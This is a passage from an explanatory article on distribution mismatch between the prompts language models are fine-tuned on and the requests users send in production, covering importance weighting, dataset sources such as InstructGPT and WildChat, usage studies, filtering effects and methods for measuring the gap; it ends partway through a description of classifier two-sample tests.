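# Distribution mismatch between the data language models are fine-tuned on and the requests they meet in use

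## What the mismatch is and where it enters training

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build one in two broad phases. They first train it on an enormous body of text, which gives it a general command of language and many facts. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of requests and answers, until it responds roughly as a helpful assistant would. They usually have to choose that collection before they know what users will ask. Distribution mismatch is the difference between that collection and the requests the model receives after release.

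The training distribution is how common each kind of prompt, context and answer is in the data a developer fine-tunes on. A prompt is the request itself, and the context is whatever comes with it, such as earlier messages, an attached file or the output of a search tool. The production distribution is how common each kind of prompt and context is once people use the model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) defines "natural prompt distribution shift" as a measurable change in users' prompts after release, relative to the prompts in the fine-tuning data.

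### What each stage takes in, and who chooses it

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data for every training stage, with counts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage, pretraining, used a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including crawled web text and academic PDFs. The developer decides which documents to keep and how heavily to weight them, but most of the documents were not written in response to a request. Pretraining and fine-tuning are not sharply separate, though, because a later stretch of 100 billion tokens, which the team calls midtraining, deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning.

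In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer chooses both the prompts and the answers, then trains the pretrained model to reproduce those answers. Human labelers wrote the answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday chat, the team assembled 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources. About 14% came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations from people who consented to the use of their data in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Much of the rest came from public datasets and from prompts that other models had generated.

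The third stage needs preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a judgement of which is better. In the standard pipeline described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the SFT model generates several answers, people compare them, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they would prefer. So the developer now chooses judges as well as prompts. About 40 labelers, mostly English speakers, made the judgements for InstructGPT, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use the model.

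Preference optimisation then trains the model towards the preferred answers. At this point the literature calls the model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. There are two main routes:

- In reinforcement learning, the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. These answers are on-policy data, because they come from the model in training.
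- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer skips the reward model and trains on stored pairs. The pairs are often off-policy data: answers from another model, an earlier version or a person.

Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on 259,922 prompts and then with reinforcement learning on a mixture of general chat, mathematics and code. In many DPO pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, so no person judged those pairs.

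A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and the prompts (prompt shift), the answers (response shift), or both can differ from those in its training data. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) considered unfamiliar inputs a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy.

To set the SFT proportions, the Olmo team started from a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and watched the benchmark scores. For DPO, it compared nine hand-made mixes with near-uniform random sampling. It chose between finished versions partly by "vibe tests", in which people tried the model and formed an impression. It also capped WildChat at 35% of the DPO mix by hand, explaining, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." These are sensible ways to build a good model, but benchmark scores and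 impressions don't estimate how often users send each kind of request.

Some of the mismatch is intentional. The team removed or thinned out excess bare greetings and requests for images, since Olmo cannot produce images, and found that this improved the model's behavior. A training set that copied production exactly would not necessarily train the best model. The mismatch becomes a problem when a developer forgets about it or has never measured it.

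Outsiders cannot check closed models for this mismatch. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists web crawls, licensed and private datasets, synthetic data, and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. The training data also includes user chats when users submit feedback, report a bug or otherwise permit their use, and these users may well differ from the rest. Anthropic (2026) gives a similar list for its later Claude 5.5 models. Neither document states what proportion of the data comes from each source.

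Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, but the choice of data for it still matters a great deal. For the largest InstructGPT models, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 65 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on public instruction datasets, the resulting model did worse on prompts from OpenAI's users than the supervised model they had trained on their own data. This result is consistent with mismatch hurting performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the datasets differed in their answers as well as their prompts.

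Developers also usually run these stages more than once. In production systems, they keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each round can bring the training data closer to the requests the model meets in production or move it further away.

### When the requests change, and when the right answers do

Two different things can go wrong between training and use. One is covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur while the right answer to each input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals that treat different mixes of patients, while the link between symptoms and disease is the same in both. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the formal definition,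 which goes back to Shimodaira in 2000. If p(x) is the frequency of input x in training and q(x) is its frequency in production, covariate shift means that p(x) and q(x) differ while the probability of each answer y given x stays the same.

The other possibility is a change in what counts as a good answer, called concept shift or concept drift. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) illustrates both kinds of shift with a spam filter. If customers start receiving longer emails from other time zones but the signs of spam stay the same, that is covariate shift. Concept shift occurs when spammers adopt a new strategy, so that an email with the same features as before is now spam.

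Olmo 3's preference data is close to the second case. The GPT model that judged the pairs tended to favour long answers. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team thought this verbosity undesirable in everyday use, and limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. More prompts of the right kind would not have helped, because the judge applied the wrong standard to prompts the data already contained.

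Under covariate shift, the old examples are still correct, and a developer can give them different weights. If the right answers change, some of the old examples become wrong, and the developer needs new judgements. Raschka considers covariate shift typically the least problematic kind of shift, but warns that a severe one can still do a lot of damage.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what one includes in the input. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election. If the input includes the date, each dated question keeps the same answer and only the mix of questions changes, which is formally covariate shift. But the old training data contain no questions with the new date, which is a separate problem.

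### Wrong proportions and missing coverage

Coverage is whether, and how often, a kind of situation that occurs in production appears in the training data. A kind of request can be too rare in the data or missing entirely, and survey researchers have long distinguished these two problems. They draw a sample from a sampling frame, such as a telephone list. Sampling bias arises when some people on the list are less likely to be selected, while coverage error arises when people are missing from the list. *TED-On* (2019) quotes a survey textbook's point that coverage error "exists before the sample is drawn". A larger sample therefore does not correct it. *balance* (2023) describes a magazine's election poll that sampled 10 million people and still got the result wrong because the frame did not match the voters.

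A language model's list of data sources serves as its sampling frame, and coverage can differ by training stage. For example, Olmo 3's tool-use dataset supplies 227,579 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 11% of the SFT total, but none for direct preference optimization (DPO).

A dataset can also cover a category well but lack particular combinations within it. That tool-use data has many examples, but the ones recorded with real tool servers or live web search all have a single user message. Users send a second message only in the examples where a language model simulated the tools.

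A model may still handle a kind of request that has no examples in the fine-tuning data, by generalising from similar cases or from something it learned in pretraining. The fine-tuning data contain no evidence either way.

### The importance-weight identity

If only the proportions are wrong, a short piece of algebra connects the two distributions. Let e(x) be the error rate of a finished model on requests of kind x. Its production error is the average of e(x), with each kind counted as often as it occurs in production. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives:

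production error = Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · e(x)

The importance weight q(x)/p(x) is an input's frequency in production divided by its frequency in training. The production error equals the average, over the training distribution, of each input's error multiplied by its importance weight.

Take an assistant that handles three kinds of request. All the numbers here are illustrative.

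| Request | Share of training data | Share of production | Importance weight | Failure rate | Points added to test failures | Points added to production failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 5% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Document editing | 18% | 30% | 1.67 | 10% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Tool tasks | 2% | 20% | 10 | 40% | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 6.6% | 13.5% |

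On a test set with the same proportions of each kind of request as the training data, the model fails on 6.6% of requests. In use, it fails on 13.5%, about twice as many, because users send a different mix of requests. Its failure rate on each kind of request is the same in both cases.

A developer who relies on the test score will also prioritize the wrong fixes. Halving the failure rate on short questions would add 2 points to the test score, and halving it on tool tasks would add only 0.4. In production, the same improvements would add 1.25 and 4 points, respectively.

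The identity requires two conditions. First, e(x) must mean the same thing in both populations, which fails if the standard for a good answer has changed or if the tool tasks in the test set are easier than the ones users bring. Second, every kind of request that occurs in production must also occur in training. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states this formally as the requirement that the training probability be above zero wherever the production probability is.

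The second condition would fail if, for example, the training data had been 80% short questions, 20% document editing and no tool tasks. The weight for tool tasks would be 20% divided by zero, which is undefined. The weighted average over the available data would include 2.5 points from short questions and 3 from editing, for a total of 5.5%. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 5.5%, if the model never fails at tool tasks, to 25.5%, if it always does. The failure rate on the ordinary test would be 6.0%, slightly better than before, because the test would also lack tool tasks, the hardest category.

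Very large finite weights also cause trouble. With a weight of 10, each tool task in the test set counts as much as 16 short questions, so a handful of examples can dominate the estimate. Statisticians call this a small effective sample size.

### Why a held-out split cannot reveal the problem

Developers normally test a model on examples they set aside before training. If they pick those examples at random from the data they collected, the test set has the same mix of examples as the training set, apart from chance differences. Testing on it reveals whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. But a test set should also represent the conditions of real use, as *When not to use machine learning* (2022) points out, and a set can detect memorisation well without representing those conditions at all.

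Collecting more of the same data makes the error estimate more precise but does not correct it. In the example, the error measured on a larger held-out set would settle closer to 6.6%. Cross-validation, which repeats the split many times and averages the results, has the same limitation. Kimura and Hino show that its nearly unbiased estimate of error depends on the training and production distributions being equal.

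Breaking the score down by kind of request helps somewhat. A held-out set of 1,000 examples would contain about 20 tool tasks, with about 8 failures, which an attentive developer might notice. But the developer couldn't tell from the sourced data that tool tasks make up a fifth of production, and would have to measure that share in production or estimate it well. If the sources contain no tool tasks, the breakdown will omit them entirely.

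In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested whether deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, give a realistic estimate of error on new data. They used language-processing tasks that predate today's assistants. Even the most biased splits often underestimated the error on newly collected data from the same domain, and they concluded that the covariate shift assumption did not hold there. Missing coverage might also explain part of the result, since rearranging a sample cannot add anything the sample lacks. They recommend first collecting multiple independent test sets, though they still prefer several biased splits to several random ones.

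## How fine-tuning prompts are sourced, and what each source leaves out

A real request can enter a fine-tuning dataset only if someone sends it to a product that records it, under terms that allow training on the record. The developer then removes duplicates, private details, and unwanted languages or topics. Each of these steps excludes some kinds of request more often than others.

A little algebra connects the filters to the importance weights. Let s(x) be the fraction of production requests of kind x that pass every filter, and let S be the fraction of all requests that do. Then:

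p(x) = q(x) · s(x) / S, and so q(x) / p(x) = S / s(x)

Suppose the filters keep 16% of short questions, 6% of editing requests and 1% of tool tasks. If these make up 50%, 30% and 20% of production requests, as in the earlier example, the filters keep 10% of requests overall. The training shares are then 80%, 18% and 2%, the same as in that example. The weight for tool tasks is 10% divided by 1%, or 10.

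Several filters can together make a kind of request much rarer in the data, even if none of them is severe. If three filters in a row each pass tool tasks at half the rate of short questions, tool tasks become eight times rarer relative to short questions. If any filter blocks a kind of request completely, s(x) is zero for those requests and the data contain no examples of them.

The formula describes only prompts that users sent. Developers also add prompts from paid writers, researchers and other models, and some of these may be unlike anything users ask.

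### Paid labelers and test-console users

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how many prompts came from each source at each stage of InstructGPT's training. Customers of the earlier GPT-3 mostly sent it text to continue, such as the opening of a story or a list of worked examples, and seldom sent plain instructions. OpenAI therefore had few real instructions to train on, and asked its contractors to write some.

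The labelers wrote three kinds of prompt. The first were arbitrary tasks, which the labelers were asked to keep varied. The second paired an instruction with several example queries and answers. The third were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first rewrote the applications as vague, high-level tasks, so even these prompts, the closest to real demand, lacked the details of the original applications.

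OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. After that it could collect instructions from the Playground, a web page where API customers try out models by hand. The final training sets combined the two sources in very different proportions:

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from Playground customers | Labeler share |
|---|---|---|---|
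| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

The totals are about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. The model first learned to imitate good answers, mostly to labelers' prompts, and reinforcement learning then trained it entirely on customers' prompts. The 89% figure overstates how much variety the labelers contributed, because the team often built several training examples from one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it.

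Prompts from the two sources differed in length as well as topic. In the supervised data, labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and customers' prompts 153. Answers to labelers' prompts were shorter, averaging 38 tokens against 88 for customers' prompts. The worked examples probably explain much of this, since they make a prompt long and often call for a one-word answer. Labelers also seem to have avoided unpleasant subjects. Annotators marked 6.9% of the reward-model training prompts as sensitive, against 0.9% of the supervised ones. The gap is large, though the annotations are incomplete because the team changed the categories during the project.

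OpenAI's Playground data also exclude everything from customers who used the API in production, meaning inside finished applications, because consent was easier to get in the Playground. There, an alert appeared every time a user switched to an InstructGPT model, explaining that OpenAI might train on the prompts. People using another company's application would not have seen it. As a result, the data contain too many prompts from people trying out a model and none from the products they went on to build.

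The team then removed prompts that shared a long opening and kept at most roughly 200 from each customer. This is a sensible way to get variety, but it discards information about how often each kind of prompt was sent. An application that sends the same template a million times a day would contribute at most 200 prompts, and perhaps only one.

The missing context affected evaluation too. The researchers at first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how customers would use the output. They noted that having Playground data instead of production data added to the speculation.

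Contractors sorted the API prompts in the reward-model data into ten uses:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails, advertisements and so on) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a supplied text or list of options | 2.6% |
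| Extraction | 1.9% |

The reinforcement-learning prompts had a similar mix.

### Academic task collections

OpenAI could have avoided most of this work by using existing research datasets. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are large collections of language-processing tasks with written instructions added. Researchers mostly designed the underlying tasks so that a program could score the answers, which favors classification, short factual questions and, to some extent, summarization and translation. Open-ended writing is scarce because there is no simple way to automatically score the quality of a story or the tact of an email.

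Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0. They compared the resulting models with InstructGPT on Playground prompts from customers whose prompts were not in InstructGPT's training data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what API customers asked for, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also thought that it is hard to make public datasets as varied as real users' inputs.

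Those preference rates exaggerate the effect of the prompts, because InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning and the other two models had not. OpenAI's supervised model is a fairer comparison, and the FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with it and the T0 model 26.8%. Fine-tuning on about 13,000 examples from OpenAI's labelers and customers therefore produced a model that people preferred to those fine-tuned on a million academic examples.

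The difference in answers already makes this result harder to interpret, and labelers wrote 89% of the supervised model's own prompts, so those prompts were hardly a sample of customer requests. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a large collection built around easily scored tasks is a poor substitute for a small one built around the things people want written.

### Public chat logs

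Researchers outside the large companies now have two collections of about a million real conversations each. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the larger one, WildChat, between April 2023 and May 2024 through two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. They hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. Users needed no account but had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm it.

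The offer probably appealed most to people who couldn't get ChatGPT any other way, wanted GPT-4 without paying for it, or preferred not to log in. Consistent with this, about 30% of users' IP addresses were in Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. Only 53% of the turns (a turn is one user message with the chatbot's response) are in English. The researchers' budget also limited which conversations were collected, since they had to suspend the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

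Anonymity probably affected WildChat's content. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat as unsafe, most of them for sexual content. It flagged 0.16% of user turns in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to post publicly. Both sets contain conversations with OpenAI's models, so much of the difference presumably comes from who contributed and what they were willing to share.

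A few enthusiasts can also visibly affect the data. One prompt for getting around the models' safety training appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users.

LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a free website where visitors could talk to many different models or compare two side by side. It has about 210,000 users, close to WildChat's 205,000. Visitors to the site came to try out chatbots, so the dataset probably contains many test questions and less sustained work. Its shorter user turns are consistent with this. They average 70 tokens, compared with 296 in WildChat, though some extremely long prompts raise WildChat's average. English accounts for 78% of the turns.

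Zhao and colleagues compared these collections with three from other sources. Experts wrote the prompts in Dolly, crowd contributors wrote those in Open Assistant, and a language model generated those in Alpaca.

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user turn | Languages | User turns flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 1.0 | 20 | 1 | 0.01% |
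| Dolly | Experts | 1.0 | 110 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | 2.3 | 33 | 11 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who posted their chats | 3.5 | 94 | 41 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-comparison site | 2.0 | 70 | 65 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 2.5 | 296 | 68 | 6.05% |

The LMSYS figure for unsafe turns comes from only 1,000 examples, but it matches the pattern in InstructGPT, where people who write prompts for a dataset rarely write the unsafe ones that real users send. Contributors' backgrounds also affect the mix. Spanish makes up 17.6% of the turns in Open Assistant and 2.7% in WildChat, a gap that is more likely to reflect who volunteered than how much Spanish speakers use chatbots.

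The researchers also tested how well each dataset covers the others by fine-tuning a small model, Llama-2 7B, on the opening prompts of one dataset and measuring how well it predicted the opening prompts of the rest. The version trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any other model except those trained directly on these datasets. WildChat therefore seems to include much of what the other public sets contain. Testing how closely it resembles the private traffic of a commercial assistant would require data from inside the company.

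### Prompts generated by models

Developers can also have a model write the prompts, usually by giving it some examples and asking for more. This is cheap, raises few privacy problems, and can produce as many prompts as they want.

Alpaca (2023) shows the typical weaknesses in an extreme form. Its 52,002 prompts average 20 tokens, with a standard deviation of 15, so nearly all are short. Each is a complete request in a single message, whereas real users paste in half a document, refer to something they mentioned earlier, or leave out an important detail. A generator given a handful of tidy examples, with no document or earlier conversation to draw on, tends to produce more like them.

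Current models can generate much more realistic prompts if a developer asks for long, messy or multi-turn requests, but the developer must first notice that these are missing. The generated prompts also don't show how often real users send such requests.

### Setting the sources against measured use

For a long time outsiders had little to compare these fine-tuning datasets with. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed account from inside OpenAI. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and used language models to sort the messages into categories without anyone on the team reading them.

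Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up about 77% of ChatGPT conversations. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for 10.2% of messages, and computer programming for only 4.2%. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarize text that the user supplied. In InstructGPT's data, generation prompts outnumbered rewriting and summarization prompts combined by about four to one. The categories do not match exactly, since OpenAI's contractors counted a reply to a supplied email as generation, but some of the difference is probably real. People trying out a new model tend to ask it for something new, such as a story, while daily users often have a draft to fix.

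WildChat differs from ChatGPT as well. In a sample of 1,000 of its English conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or help with writing, and 6.3% with a request for factual information. In July 2024, soon after the WildChat collection ended, writing made up 36% of ChatGPT use and seeking information 14%. Here too the definitions differ, and the classifiers may account for part of the gap. But a developer who assumed that ChatGPT had the same proportions as WildChat would probably train on too many writing requests and too few factual questions.

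What users ask for also changes over time. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mainly because existing users changed their habits. Requests involving images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Users mostly ask for what a product can already do, so an old log will lack requests for abilities added later. OpenAI had earlier faced the same problem with GPT-3, whose customers seldom sent instructions.

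The researchers in this study could not read ChatGPT messages, so they checked their classifiers against human judgments on WildChat. If a kind of request is common in ChatGPT but rare in WildChat, errors in classifying it could have gone unnoticed.

#### Work accounts, APIs and agents

The 2025 study and OpenAI's regular public data both cover individuals' accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses as a result. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also excludes education accounts, so it understates educational use.

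Other studies now describe some of the missing traffic. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise use, and one of their samples had more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organizations. They found a broad range of office work, including writing, technical work, communication and pulling information together.

For agents, the picture depends heavily on what one counts. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared Codex with ChatGPT as of June 2026:

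| Group | Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |

A developer sampling individual users at random would see almost no Codex use, while one sampling output text from organizations would see mostly Codex. Developers therefore have to choose whether to measure production use by users, conversations, messages or tokens. Fine-tuning datasets usually count prompts, which gives a two-line question the same weight as a request that takes an agent hours. This is a valid way to count, but it can make the most demanding work look negligible.

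Agent use is also growing quickly. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found that growth was fastest outside Codex's original audience of software developers. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. A training set of plain questions and answers therefore leaves out tool use, which is common even in ordinary chat.

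Claude's traffic shows a similar split. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that customers used both its chat product and its API heavily for coding, but that coding and office administration made up a larger share of API use. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding had continued to move from the chat product into automated API workflows. Fine-tuning sets drawn only from recent chats would therefore contain less and less coding, even if customers were using the model for coding more than ever.

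The latest of these reports, from June, classifies what each conversation produced (Anthropic, 2026). Explanations were the most common output of Claude's chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general work), at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth.

A dataset could contain the right number of blog posts and still represent only one way people use a model to write them. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained a single human prompt.

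The date of collection also affects which requests a sample contains. Personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, which would cover both weekdays and a weekend but could easily miss tax season.

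#### Comparing web pages with requests

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, made a similar comparison for pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning. It compared the types of websites in large web collections with the types of requests people send to chatbots. News sites supplied close to 40% of the tokens, but under 1% of the requests were for news.

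The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts tokens and the other counts queries, and a news article is much longer than most questions. A document's topic is also a poor guide to what a model can learn from it. A model can learn about geography, law, medicine or how to write a clear paragraph from news articles, and all of these help with requests that have nothing to do with news.

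Comparing topics also can't show whether the model does badly on the topics with little text. Two collections with identical topics could still differ in difficulty, language, length, or how much the user had already explained. Because later fine-tuning changes how the model responds, a topical mismatch in pretraining data is also weak evidence about the mismatch that remains in the finished assistant. The comparison is more useful as a rough guide to which topics have little web text.

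### What consent, contracts and cleaning remove

Many of the gaps come from rules about whose data a developer may use. Chat users can often opt out of having their conversations used for training, and contracts with business customers commonly forbid training on their data unless the customer agrees. People who handle medical records, legal disputes or company secrets have more reason than most to opt out or use a business account, so their requests are probably underrepresented.

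The usage studies do not fully solve this, because they often apply the same exclusions. Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study excluded users who had opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or were not logged in, as well as business accounts, banned accounts and deleted conversations. Its sample is therefore closer to the chats OpenAI could train on than to everything people ask ChatGPT. A training set could match the study's proportions exactly and still miss the users the study left out.

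Cleaning the data also removes some kinds of request more than others. To protect customers, the InstructGPT team dropped training prompts that contained personal information. CVs, complaints, references and replies to emails nearly always include names, while questions about history rarely include a private person's details. The WildChat team kept conversations containing personal information but anonymized the details, which preserves the kind of request but makes the text less like what users type.

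Which text gets removed as unsafe depends on who or what judges it. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of user turns and the other 6.05%, but their flags overlapped on only 3.73%. Dropping every turn that either one flagged would remove 10.46%. Some of those turns are requests a model needs to learn to refuse or handle carefully, so a developer who deletes them has to get such examples elsewhere.

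Language filters can remove more data. Restricting WildChat to English would discard 47% of its turns. InstructGPT's data were at least 96% English even without such a filter. The model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages, but not reliably enough for someone who works in Thai.

Keeping only the first turn of each conversation is a common simplification that would discard about 61% of WildChat's turns. Later messages differ in kind from opening ones. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers, then writes "10 more". The second message is meaningless without the first, and a model trained only on opening messages gets no practice at interpreting messages like it.

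If a developer kept only English first turns that neither classifier flagged, and the three filters acted independently, about 19% of WildChat's turns would remain (0.53 × 0.39 × 0.90). The filters are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Files are harder to account for because a log can contain a request without the material it refers to. "Fix the totals in the second sheet" is useless as a training prompt without the spreadsheet. Dropping such requests removes a common kind of office work from the training data, but keeping them without the files teaches the model to answer without the information it needs. The problem is worse for agents, since they often find the relevant files themselves, and the user's message may be the smallest part of what the model reads.

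## Measuring how far a training set is from production

A developer may know that consent rules and filters have removed some kinds of request but not know how far the remaining data are from production. To find out, the developer can compare a sample of training prompts with a sample of production prompts. This comparison involves three questions: whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, where they differ, and whether the difference affects the model's answers. A single distance score is mostly evidence about the first question, though it is easily mistaken for evidence about the third.

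### Counting requests by category

The simplest method is to sort both sets into the same categories and compare the shares. In the earlier example, short questions, document editing and tool tasks made up 80%, 18% and 2% of the training data, and 50%, 30% and 20% of production. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)| = ½ (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.18) = 0.30

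This means the developer would have to replace 30% of the training examples with other kinds of request to match production.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of production from training is the average logarithm of the importance weight, with each kind of request counted as often as it occurs in production:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)] = 0.5 ln 0.625 + 0.3 ln 1.67 + 0.2 ln 10 ≈ 0.38 nats

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. The KL divergence of training from production is only 0.24 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), because it weights the shortage of tool tasks by their 2% share of the training data.

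Missing coverage affects these measures very differently. In the earlier variant of the example, where the training data had no tool tasks, total variation distance would still be 0.30, while KL(q‖p) would become infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each set with an even mixture of the two, but it would rise only from about 0.07 to 0.09 nats. It is therefore safer to list the categories with no training examples separately than to rely on a summary number to detect them.

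Comparing category counts is the most direct way to find where two sets differ, since each category has its own importance weight. But the method depends on having suitable categories. OpenAI's InstructGPT taxonomy, for example, had ten categories but none specifically for tool tasks, which would have ended up under "Other".

#### Classifying private traffic with a model

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic uses to find the categories in its traffic without people reading the conversations. It works as follows:

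1. A language model summarizes one attribute of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centers.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
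4. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still reveals something private. Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It placed 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Clio may be less accurate on real conversations, which are probably messier. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81.

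The Clio paper also reports running Clio on two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in both datasets and in Claude's traffic. But WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what the models could do.

To compare training data with production data, a developer should pool the two sets, cluster them together, and then count how much of each set falls in each cluster. Clustering the sets separately would produce two lists of clusters that don't correspond to each other.

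The privacy protections make rare requests hard to see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private information can be extracted from such systems, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum cluster size. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that minimum would hide any cluster with less than 0.05% of the traffic. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

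Labeling errors also distort the comparison, especially for rare categories. Suppose a model labels every tool task correctly but also labels 3% of short questions as tool tasks. The measured share of tool tasks would be 4.4% in training and 21.5% in production, so their estimated importance weight would be 4.9 instead of 10.

Errors and disagreements of this kind are common. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) had two language models label biology abstracts on eight attributes, averaging about 13 options each. The models agreed on 69% of the labels, and two runs of the same model agreed on 84%. Using the same labeler and instructions for both sets at least prevents a change of labeler from being mistaken for a change in requests.

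### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A developer can avoid choosing categories by training a classifier to guess which set each prompt came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of prompts from the two sets and label each one with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two parts.
3. Train the classifier on one part.
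4. Measure its accuracy on the other part.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. On n test prompts, guessing averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

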